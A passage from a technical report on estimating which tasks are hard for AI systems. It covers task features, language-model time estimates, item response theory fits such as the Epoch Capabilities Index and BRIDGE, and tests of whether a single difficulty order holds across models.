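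Their most useful single group of features measures uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes out its reasoning about a task, and a smaller model calculates how unpredictable each next word in that reasoning is. Computing the features for 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for attempting each task ten times.

A large gap between predicted and actual difficulty may also reveal a faulty task. Krsteski and Meyer predicted that one repair in SWE-bench Verified would be of about average difficulty, but only 9% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark had already flagged that task for missing information. Another repair was easier than predicted, and the audit had discussed it as a case of contamination, in which models had probably seen the solution. These two cases only illustrate the check, which takes little extra work once the agents have run.

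### When the features depend on a solution

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) reports a much higher AUC of 0.863, using 54 simple features and no language model. The AUC measures how well these features predict whether a single agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, solves a task at least once in several runs. Because there is only one agent, differences in ability between agents cannot inflate the result. The agent failed more often when the reference solution deleted many lines or made many separate edits far apart.

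These features are available only after somebody has solved the task. Without them, repository features such as size and number of folders still gave 0.839. But there were about 29 tasks per repository, and Al-Haque and Johnson split the tasks at random, so the same repositories appeared in both the training and test data. Their model may have partly learned which repositories were easy, which would not help with a new repository.

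Features of the problem's wording alone gave just 0.599. They were mostly counts of grammatical properties, such as ambiguous pronouns and nested clauses, which reflect little of what the problem requires. In Ge and colleagues' work, a language model that rated only the problem statement reached 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.845 when it also saw the solution, tests and repository. Part of the 0.786 comes from knowing the agents' abilities.

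### Asking a language model how long people would take

A simpler method is to describe a task to a language model and ask how hard it is. WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, uses such estimates because its creator could not afford to time people. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores from 25% to 95%. Their estimates for the same task sometimes differed more than tenfold. Combined, the estimates implied a time horizon of about 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months.

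The creator had also guessed the times for three tasks before seeing the models' estimates. These guesses were about a third as long as the models' for a score of 25% and an eighth as long for a score of 95%. Overestimating every time by the same factor would lengthen all the horizons by that factor but leave the doubling time unchanged, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. Here the factor grew with the score, so correcting for it made the horizons three to eight times shorter and also lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The uncertainty ranges of the original and corrected doubling times overlap, so the trend is more believable than any single horizon.

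The best way to check such guesses is to time people on a random sample of the tasks, including some long ones. Three guesses by one person are a poor substitute for these timings. A language model should replace human experts only if its guesses are at least as accurate as the expert estimates that METR checked. Researchers can also compare the guesses with times inferred from which systems solve the tasks, as a method called BRIDGE does. Agreement among several language models is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

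The WeirdML guesses partly failed a consistency test. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when calculated from the high scores than from the low ones, and the gap was larger with the creator's own guesses. The two horizons should have been about the same if the guessed times were accurate and human time were enough to predict success. The gap doesn't show which condition failed.

AI systems' past results can also influence the guesses. Where possible, the WeirdML prompts included code that AI systems had written for the task and the score it earned, so the guesses may partly reflect how hard the task had already proved for machines. No such code exists for a task that machines cannot yet do at all. A fair test of whether guesses predict the solve order would collect them before there are any results, then compare them with the order in which the tasks are solved.

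The prompt should also specify whose difficulty to estimate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.7 rate each task twice, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate.

### Why formal measures seldom settle the matter

Computational complexity, a mathematical theory of difficulty, classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, usually in the worst case. A complexity class therefore describes an infinite family of problems. A single benchmark item has one fixed answer, so a program that prints this answer solves it almost instantly. The class may also matter little in practice. The time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially on boards of unlimited size, but a computer beat the world champion on the ordinary board in 1997.

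Problems in the same family can also differ greatly in difficulty. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one. Yet programs routinely solve formulas from chip design with millions of variables. Random formulas with three variables in each clause tend to be hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and are much easier with far fewer or far more. Worst-case complexity is the same for all these formulas, so it cannot rank them by difficulty.

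Most tasks in AI benchmarks have no precise mathematical definition. In the 1980s, researchers began to call a problem AI-complete if they believed that solving it would require solving all of artificial intelligence. The name imitates "NP-complete", but calling a problem NP-complete requires a proof that every problem in a defined class can be converted into it. Researchers called language understanding and machine translation AI-complete without any such proof. Even if they had been right, the label could not have been used to rank these problems, since all AI-complete problems would be equally hard. Millions of people were using machine translation by the 2010s, when no system could yet hold an open-ended conversation.

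### Choosing between features, people and no estimate

For a designer who already has results on similar tasks, task features are the easiest way to sort new tasks by difficulty. Picking the harder of two tasks 68% of the time is good enough to balance a test between easy and hard items. On a new benchmark, the accuracy is 60%, which equals a Kendall correlation of 0.2. A ranking of ten tasks would then have about 18 of its 45 pairs in the wrong order, so grouping tasks into a few broad bands would be more sensible than ranking them all.

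Human measures are worth the expense when a forecast depends on a few tasks that people can finish, in a domain where human completion time has predicted machine success before. Timing even a few people also helps indicate how far to trust a language model's guesses about the remaining tasks.

Neither approach is much use for a task that nobody has solved and that looks unlike anything in the training data. Such a task has no completion time or reference solution, and its demands may exceed the top of the scales. Giving it a middling difficulty score would make it look as well understood as the tasks ranked near it. A forecaster can instead give it a wide range of dates and leave it out of the ranking.

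## Estimating difficulty from which systems succeed

AI systems' results on a set of tasks are the most direct evidence of which tasks are hard for machines. The simplest measure is the failure rate, the share of systems that fail a task. But different systems have usually attempted different tasks, because few developers test a new system on every old benchmark. A task that only strong systems have attempted can therefore have the same failure rate as a much easier task that only weak systems have attempted. For this reason, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a task's difficulty should depend on the capability of the systems that failed it, as well as on how many failed. Item response theory does this by estimating the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

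### The one-parameter model

The derivation starts from the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose every system has a strength, every item has a resistance, and the odds equal strength divided by resistance. A system with a strength of 6 then has odds of 3 to 1 on an item with a resistance of 2, or a 75% chance of success.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If θ is the logarithm of the strength and b is the logarithm of the resistance, then

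ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

and solving for the chance of success, p, gives

p = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. A system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the item's difficulty, an 88% chance when its ability is 2 units higher, and a 12% chance when it is 2 units lower. The Elo formula for programming contests is the same model in different units, and one unit here is about 174 Elo points.

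Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Suppose only strong systems attempted item A, only weak systems attempted item B, and half of each group succeeded. Both items have a 50% failure rate, but if results on other items, which both groups attempted, show that the strong systems are 2 units more able, then A is 2 units harder than B. The strong systems should succeed on B 88% of the time.

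If every system has attempted every item equally often, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the distances between the items. The number of successes on an item then contains all the information the results provide about its difficulty, a property the textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls the sufficiency of sum scores.

Multiple-choice questions need an extra term, because even a weak system sometimes guesses correctly. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses p = c + (1 − c)σ(θ − b), where c is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, c is about 25%, so a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time.

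### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter model also gives each item its own slope, a, which psychologists call its discrimination:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

On an item with a steep slope, a small increase in ability greatly improves the chance of success. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that a more able system still has a better chance on every item. But the items' order of difficulty is no longer the same for every system.

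Suppose one item has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 3, and another has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.5. A system with an ability of 0 succeeds on the first item 5% of the time and on the second 50% of the time. A system with an ability of 2 succeeds 95% and 73% of the time. The first item is therefore harder than the second for the weaker system but easier for the stronger one. Difficulty ranks items by the ability needed for a 50% chance of success, and the ranking at 80% may be different. In the one-parameter model, the items' curves never cross, so the model assumes a single difficulty order. A ranking from that model is therefore not evidence that such an order exists.

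Slopes can also reduce the effect of faulty items. If an item's answer key is wrong, strong systems may fail it as often as weak ones do. The item then gets a slope near zero and has little influence on the estimated abilities. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) mentions this as a possible advantage over plain accuracy, which counts every item equally.

### Whole benchmarks on one scale

Item response theory requires a record of which items each system got right, and developers often publish only an overall score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore apply the same curve to whole benchmarks:

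score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is an AI model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models scored on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method compares benchmarks through models that attempted more than one. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the gap between predicted and reported scores, with a small penalty on large values.

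GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3.0, α(C − D) for GPT-5 is 2 × (2.65 − 3.0), or −0.7, which gives a predicted score of about 33%. For GPT-4 it is −2.8, which gives about 6%. A model would need a capability of 3.0 to score 50% and about 4.1 to score 90%. That increase of about 1.1 is slightly larger than the 1.05 difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

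Among the real benchmarks, the method rates FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, as much harder than the Visual Physics Comprehension Test. The method cannot represent a model that is strong at programming but weak at interpreting images, because it gives each model only one capability score.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes also has no effect. In the example, a capability of 1.325, a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 4 again give −0.7. The zero and unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

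Ho and colleagues fix the scale's zero and unit with a single benchmark, WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions. They set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 then predicts a WinoGrande score of about 93%. When they used other benchmarks as the anchor, the estimates tended to change very little. Relative distances do not depend on the values assigned to the anchor, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16 on this scale, would be about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 with any zero and unit.

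The same formula produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, except for the two models with fixed scores.

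WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The table shows the capability needed to reach three scores, as calculated from the formula.

| Score | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 139 |
| 50% | 145 | 145 |
| 80% | 163 | 152 |

Models solve WeirdML before ARC-AGI if a score of 20% counts as solved, but with a threshold of 80% they solve ARC-AGI first, by 11 points, which is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ranking benchmarks by difficulty alone predicts the order in which models reach 50%, so a forecaster who cares about another threshold also needs each benchmark's slope.

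### What benchmark averages hide

A benchmark's slope depends largely on how much its questions differ in difficulty. The post *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that a designer can write a thousand questions of similar difficulty to measure a narrow range of capability precisely, or vary their difficulty to cover a wide range with few questions at each level.

For example, suppose every question follows the one-parameter model. One benchmark has only questions of difficulty 3, and another has half its questions at difficulty 1 and half at difficulty 5. A system with an ability of 3 scores 50% on both. At an ability of 4, it scores 73% on the first and 61% on the second. The second benchmark's curve is shallower even though its questions are just as good at separating systems. A fit to its average scores would also give it a difficulty of roughly 3, although it contains no question of that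 difficulty.

Average scores can therefore fail to reflect progress. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each item in 25 benchmarks and compared each benchmark's items with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In 10 benchmarks, the items would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. Many benchmarks also had wide gaps in difficulty with no items. If a system improves only on tasks in such a gap, its score may not change, however often researchers repeat the test.

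Using averages also makes the results depend on how researchers group the questions. If they split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enter each half separately, the fit by Ho and colleagues counts the prediction error twice, which doubles the benchmark's weight. Entering each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately would give MMLU 57 times its usual weight. Yet a single score from a 50-question test counts as much as a single score from MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions. In a fit to individual questions, each question would count once, however researchers grouped them.

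Ho and colleagues used average scores because results on individual items are unavailable for many benchmarks. This let them cover a much wider range of difficulty than earlier work using item response theory had. Average scores are suitable for ranking benchmarks but can't be used to rank the tasks within them.

### Tasks that no system solves

When every system fails a task, their results don't determine its difficulty. Raising the estimated difficulty makes every failure more probable, and there are no successes that it would make less probable, so the best-fitting value is infinite. A finite estimate requires an extra assumption, such as a penalty on extreme values.

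Failures still provide a lower limit on a task's difficulty. Suppose the best system fails 20 independent attempts at a task. A system with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 20 only about 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. In the one-parameter model, a chance below 14% would put the task more than 1.8 units above the system's ability, but the failures don't show whether the gap is 2 units or 20.

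Very low scores cause nearly the same problem for whole benchmarks. Rearranging the formula gives

D − C = ln((1 − s) / s) / α

where s is the score. For a score of 1%, the gap between difficulty and capability is about 4.6/α. That is 2.3 units if the slope is 2 but only 1.15 if the slope is 4. Estimating the slope requires scores from different parts of the curve, and a new benchmark may have only low ones.

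A single question can then change the estimated difficulty substantially. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.0 answers 1 of 100 questions correctly, and a model with a capability of 2.35 answers 2. The curve through these two scores has a slope of 2.0 and a difficulty of 4.3. If the second model answers one more question correctly, the slope rises to 3.2 and the difficulty falls to 3.4. This drop is about four fifths of the difference in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

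Ho and colleagues think their newest benchmarks are probably rated too hard, because few models do well on them. Most of the scores therefore lie on the flat part of the curve, where difficulty estimates are much more uncertain. An estimated slope that is too shallow would make the benchmarks seem too hard, because it overstates the gap between their difficulty and the models' capabilities.

The curve's shape is another assumption that matters most for hard tasks. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve. But the two shapes can imply very different amounts of progress before a hard benchmark is half solved. If both have the same slope at a score of 50% and α is 2, going from 1% to 50% takes 2.3 units of capability on the logistic curve but only about 1 unit on the straight line.

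The current Epoch Capabilities Index changes scores of zero to 0.1% before fitting, because its statistical method cannot handle zeros. Taken at face value, a score of 0.1% implies a gap of 86 points at WeirdML's slope and 33 points at ARC-AGI's. The index also requires every AI model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This rule helps to estimate the models' capabilities, but a new benchmark's difficulty would still be hard to estimate if they all scored near zero on it.

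Chess-style rating systems can make the difficulty of an unsolved task look more precisely measured than it is. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2025) treats AI systems and test cases as opponents. If a system succeeds on a test case, the system's rating rises and the test case's rating falls. The paper applies this method to six datasets covering images, exam questions, programming and driving, with 7 to 20 systems on each. The best systems were rated 233 to 387 points below the level needed for a 50% chance of success on the hardest test case.

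On MMLU, for example, the hardest question was rated 2,446 and the best model 2,159. The formula gives that model a 16% chance of answering the question correctly. But a test case still receives a finite rating if every model matched with it fails, because all ratings start at 1,500 and each case is matched with at most 20 models. The apparent distance to mastery therefore depends partly on the starting value and the number of models.

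The AGI-Elo ratings rank the test cases in nearly the same order as failure rates do. The ratings' rank correlation with average success was between −0.97 and −1.00 on all six datasets. This is expected under the one-parameter model, since essentially every system attempted every case.

### Converting difficulty into human time

A forecaster can learn little about what a task involves from a difficulty of 3 on an arbitrary scale. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) converts such numbers into human completion times. It fits the two-parameter model to individual tasks from five benchmarks, using results for 51% of the possible pairs of system and task. One of the benchmarks, METR's original set of 170 tasks, includes human times. On these tasks, *BRIDGE* fits a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, then uses it to predict human times for tasks in the other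 four benchmarks from AI results alone.

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. A task one unit harder takes people about 2.26 times as long, so a task 3 units harder than a one-hour task should take about eleven and a half hours. Ho and colleagues also relate their scale to METR's results, and one unit on it multiplies the time horizon by about 40. The two factors differ largely because the scales have different units.

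An R² of 0.81 is easier to reach when tasks differ widely in length, and METR's tasks range from single-step actions to machine-learning research that takes hours. The line may poorly predict how tasks that take people similar amounts of time rank in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, which a straight line cannot reproduce.

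The connection between METR's tasks and the other benchmarks also depends on only a handful of systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that had results on METR's tasks and at least one other benchmark. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had no METR results in the data, so the method compares their abilities with those of older systems through chains of shared tasks. An error in one link affects the predicted times for every task further along the chain.

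Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on four benchmarks, though only two of them had human times for comparison.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | Experts' estimates in four bands | Median predictions rise from band to band |
| Cybench | Security puzzles | Time until the first team solved each puzzle | 92.3% of predictions between half and twice the recorded time; R² = 0.45 |
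| MLE-bench | 38 machine-learning competitions, each with three standards of success | None | Valid entries need the least time; medals mostly need 4 to 64 hours |
| GDPval | Professional work from 44 occupations | None | Predictions are most often 4 to 15 minutes |

The order on MLE-bench is weak evidence. A system must submit a valid entry to win a medal, so the success rate for medals can't be higher than the rate for valid entries. Almost any method that uses success rates would rank medals as harder.

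The GDPval predictions look short for tasks that experienced professionals designed to resemble their real work. One possible reason is that Gemini 3 Pro judged the work without an expert's answer for comparison, and a lenient judge would make the tasks seem easier and therefore shorter. GDPval's average slope was also only 1.10, compared with 3.92 for METR's tasks. With these slopes, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% reduces the length of tasks a system can do by about a quarter on METR's set and by almost two thirds on GDPval.

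The Cybench result is the strongest of the four because it compares predictions with recorded times. But Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no system had solved, since its difficulty estimate would have been unreliable. The 92.3% therefore applies only to tasks that at least one system had solved, and a forecaster also needs to know about the unsolved ones. Leaving those out may also have narrowed the range of times, which could help explain why R² was only 0.45 even though most predictions were within a factor of two.

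Liu and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first converts each task's success rate into a human time, again with a line fitted to METR's tasks. Its times were much too short on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. METR's data include very weak systems, such as GPT-2, which lower the success rates on METR's tasks. If stronger systems have the same success rate on a task from another benchmark, that task is harder, but the simple method gives it the same human time. Item response theory is meant to solve this problem.

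In the second comparison, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read each task's description and estimated how long an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates varied too little to separate the longer tasks. On Cybench, they ordered the tasks roughly correctly, but their estimates were longer than the first-solve times. Since first-solve times understate how long a typical expert needs, those estimates may be more accurate than they appear, and BRIDGE's predictions, which closely match the first-solve times, may be too short.

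BRIDGE and Epoch AI's method also ranked the top systems at the time differently. Epoch AI's method placed Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE placed Claude Opus 4.5 above it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the choice of benchmarks explains the difference. Because estimated difficulties depend on estimated abilities, that choice can also affect the ranking of tasks.

### Human and machine records compared

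Ding and colleagues built a collection of six datasets with a difficulty rating for every problem. Three have ratings based on people's results in mathematics competitions, programming contests and online chess puzzles. The other three have ratings based on thousands of language models' answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and commonsense questions (WinoGrande). The researchers used item response theory for the mathematics competition problems and the three datasets rated from language models' answers. For programming and chess, they used Glicko-2, a version of Elo that allows people's abilities to change over time.

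To check the ratings from language models, they asked 50 people which problem in a pair was harder. They used 100 pairs from each dataset and took the majority vote of five people on each pair. The votes agreed with the ratings on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the WinoGrande pairs. If no pairs are tied, these figures correspond to Kendall correlations of 0.88, 0.47 and 0.47. Many participants said the ARC and WinoGrande pairs were hard to rank, so some of the disagreement may come from their own errors. The votes also show only which problems people thought were harder, and these might not be the problems people fail more often.

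Six language models generally succeeded less often on problems with higher difficulty ratings, which were based on human results. Chess was a partial exception, because Claude 3 Opus did better on some of the harder puzzles. Ding and colleagues suggest that its training data may have contained more chess.

Ding and colleagues estimated the ratings separately for each dataset in the collection and then converted them to a range of 0 to 1, so the datasets do not share a common scale. A chess puzzle and a competition problem both rated 0.5 may differ greatly in difficulty for the same system. Ranking them together would require results from systems that had attempted both.

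## Testing whether a single difficulty order exists

Researchers can rank any set of tasks by failure rate, even if different tasks are hard for strong and weak systems. A forecaster who expects machines to solve the tasks in that order assumes that the ranking holds for every system. Researchers can test this assumption in several ways using results from many systems.

### Perfect scales

The strictest kind of order is the perfect scale, described by the sociologist Louis Guttman in the 1940s, in which anyone who solves a task also solves every easier one. Questions about height form such a scale, because anyone taller than 180 cm is also taller than 170 cm. Ten tasks have 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure, but only 11 fit a given perfect scale, one for each possible number of successes. The number of tasks a system solves therefore determines which ones it solves.

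AI systems don't form a perfect scale. If they did, the best system would solve everything that any other system solves. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best model answered 85% correctly, and weaker models answered another 12% that it missed, bringing the total to 97%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 90.5% for the best model and 98.4% for all the models together. Lucky guesses probably explain part of both gaps. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 79% of the time.

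Chance also breaks the pattern on tasks whose answers can't be guessed. If a system has a 62% chance of solving one task and a 38% chance of solving a harder one, it will solve the harder task but fail the easier one about 14% of the time. A realistic order therefore has to be based on chances of success rather than single results.

### Invariant ordering

Tasks have an invariant ordering if they keep the same difficulty order for solvers of every ability. If P₁(θ) is the chance that a solver of ability θ succeeds on the first task, and so on, a list from easiest to hardest must satisfy

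P₁(θ) ≥ P₂(θ) ≥ … ≥ Pₙ(θ)

for every θ. The curves that relate ability to success may touch but never cross. Sijtsma and Junker (1996), in *A survey of theory and methods of invariant item ordering*, brought together the work on this property in psychometrics, the study of mental tests. The order should also be the same within every group of solvers that matters to the forecast, such as the models of one company.

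To check a pair of tasks, an analyst groups the systems by how many of the other tasks they solved and compares the two tasks' solve rates within each group. The table shows an invented example with 120 systems.

| Systems | Solved X | Solved Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest 40 | 4 | 18 |
| Middle 40 | 16 | 21 |
| Strongest 40 | 34 | 24 |
| All 120 | 54 | 63 |

Overall, Y looks easier than X, but the strongest systems do better on X. Suppose 12 of these 40 systems solved only X and 2 solved only Y. If the two tasks were equally hard for them, a split at least this favourable to X would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the reversal is probably real. Results from the strongest systems are the most relevant to what machines will do next.

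Checking many pairs of tasks will produce some false reversals. A hundred tasks make 4,950 pairs, so with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 50 pairs would appear reversed by chance. Repeating the check on a new set of systems would remove most of these.

A common summary statistic, the scalability coefficient, can miss a real reversal. It compares the number of systems that solved only the harder task with the number expected if success on one task were unrelated to success on the other. Suppose 17 of the 120 systems solved only X. The expected number is 120 × 0.45 × 0.475, about 25.7, so the coefficient is 1 − 17/25.7, about 0.34. That is above the usual minimum of 0.3, even though the order reverses for a third of the systems. Sijtsma (2017) describes a small search of recent studies that used this family of methods. Of those studies, 97% reported scalability coefficients, but only 22% reported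 on invariant ordering.

### When the curves of two benchmarks cross

Whole benchmarks can fail the same check, as WeirdML and ARC-AGI did in the previous section. Under the same logistic formula, the ability needed to reach a score s is difficulty + ln(s/(1 − s))/slope. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 1.0 and a slope of 3, and benchmark B has a difficulty of 0.8 and a slope of 1.

| Score | Ability needed on A | Ability needed on B |
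|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | −0.59 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.73 | 3.00 |

Systems reach 50% on B first but 90% on A first. The curves cross where 3(θ − 1.0) equals θ − 0.8, at an ability of 1.1 and a score of about 57%. B is solved first if the solve threshold is below about 57%, and A is solved first if it is higher. If the best system's ability grew by 0.5 a year, it would reach 50% on B about five months before A, but 90% on A about two and a half years before B. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly.

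Two curves with different slopes always cross somewhere, but the crossing matters in practice only if it happens at a relevant score. If B's difficulty were −2 instead of 0.8, the curves would cross at a score of about 99%, and B would come first with any ordinary threshold. The order of two benchmarks is therefore more dependable when their difficulties are far apart. Errors in the slopes also shift the crossing point. If B's difficulty stayed at 0.8 but its slope were 1.5, the curves would cross at 65% instead of 57%.

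### How many abilities the scores reflect

A single order is also doubtful if benchmarks measure separate abilities, because their relative difficulty will then differ from one model to another.

Researchers often look for separate abilities with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captures about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles general capability.

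The second component is only borderline significant when compared with random data. Models rank high on it if they do well at office work, computer use and Factorio, a factory-building game, but badly on videos, visual physics and the hardest level of FrontierMath. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with estimates based on similar cases, which may have hidden some specialisation.

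Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation in the errors of their statistical model, which gives each AI system a single capability score. The model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, its predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether AI systems can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Relative to GeoBench, software repair was therefore easier for Claude than for Gemini. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

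Later analyses have also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and a standard test did not support keeping a second factor.

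Even so, Zhu found that a single number left out useful information. He predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from scores on the other eleven. The average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small, and the average did better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, though those methods predicted less accurately overall. One dimension may therefore be enough to order benchmarks roughly, but the order of two benchmarks with similar difficulty could depend on the information it leaves out.

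Studies that find more dimensions disagree on the number. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) selects four. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which analyses individual questions, identifies three: quantitative reasoning, everyday procedures and resistance to misconceptions. The questions most typical of each factor come largely from one benchmark, so the factors may partly reflect how each benchmark words its questions. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such counts conflict because the data don't meet the method's requirements, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

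A dominant dimension can also appear because newer models are better at everything. Suppose two skills are unrelated except that developers improve both every year. If the standard deviation due to progress over time is three times that of each skill among models of the same date, the correlation between the skills is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and an analyst with data from many years would mistake the two skills for one ability. Among models released within a few months of one another, the standard deviation due to progress might be only half that of each skill, and the correlation would then be 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2.

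This affects real data too, though it is unclear by how much. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, but warns that comparing models released years apart raises these figures. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall.

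*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) avoids the problem by analysing models from one period at a time. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise some models in reasoning. But this later group had only four models, which allows at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variation even in random numbers.

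Even if every benchmark measured the same ability, there might be no invariant ordering. Benchmarks A and B in the earlier example depend on a single ability, but their curves still cross.

### Whether different systems fail the same tasks

If one order holds for all systems, they should mostly fail the same tasks. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found early evidence for this in neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Networks with different designs learned the same examples first, and the more powerful networks then learned others, which is close to a perfect scale. But the shared order disappeared on some artificial datasets, and other learning methods sometimes learned real data in a different order. The agreement therefore seems to depend on both the data and how the systems learn.

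Language models also tend to fail together. Chen tested 67 of them on 330 competition problems from MATH-500 and estimated an average correlation of 0.78 between two models' chances of failure. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, while the correlations between pairs of models would predict only about 8. These problems may be unusually hard for every model, or their answer keys may be wrong. The grading program may also have rejected correct answers; an earlier one misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

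Models that fail the same question often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second set of results, from 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports 87% agreement among models that failed the same legal question.

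These figures show that models share misconceptions, but they don't directly measure how often models fail the same questions, because they leave out every question that only one of the two models failed. For a forecaster, the more useful result from Kim and colleagues is that accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer or design. The difficulty order may therefore be more consistent among the leading models than across all models.

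People seem to differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The correlation between people's errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Today's language models learn from similar text with similar methods, which makes a common order more plausible for them than for people. A system built or trained in a very different way might not follow it.

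### Whether people and models agree

Human difficulty ratings are useful for forecasting only if what is hard for people is also hard for machines. Earlier sections reported loose agreement on kinds of task and weak agreement on single items, though the item comparisons often relied on stand-ins for difficulty, such as school grade. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used results from real students instead. The researchers gave four exams to 21 language models and used the one-parameter model to estimate how hard each question was for them.

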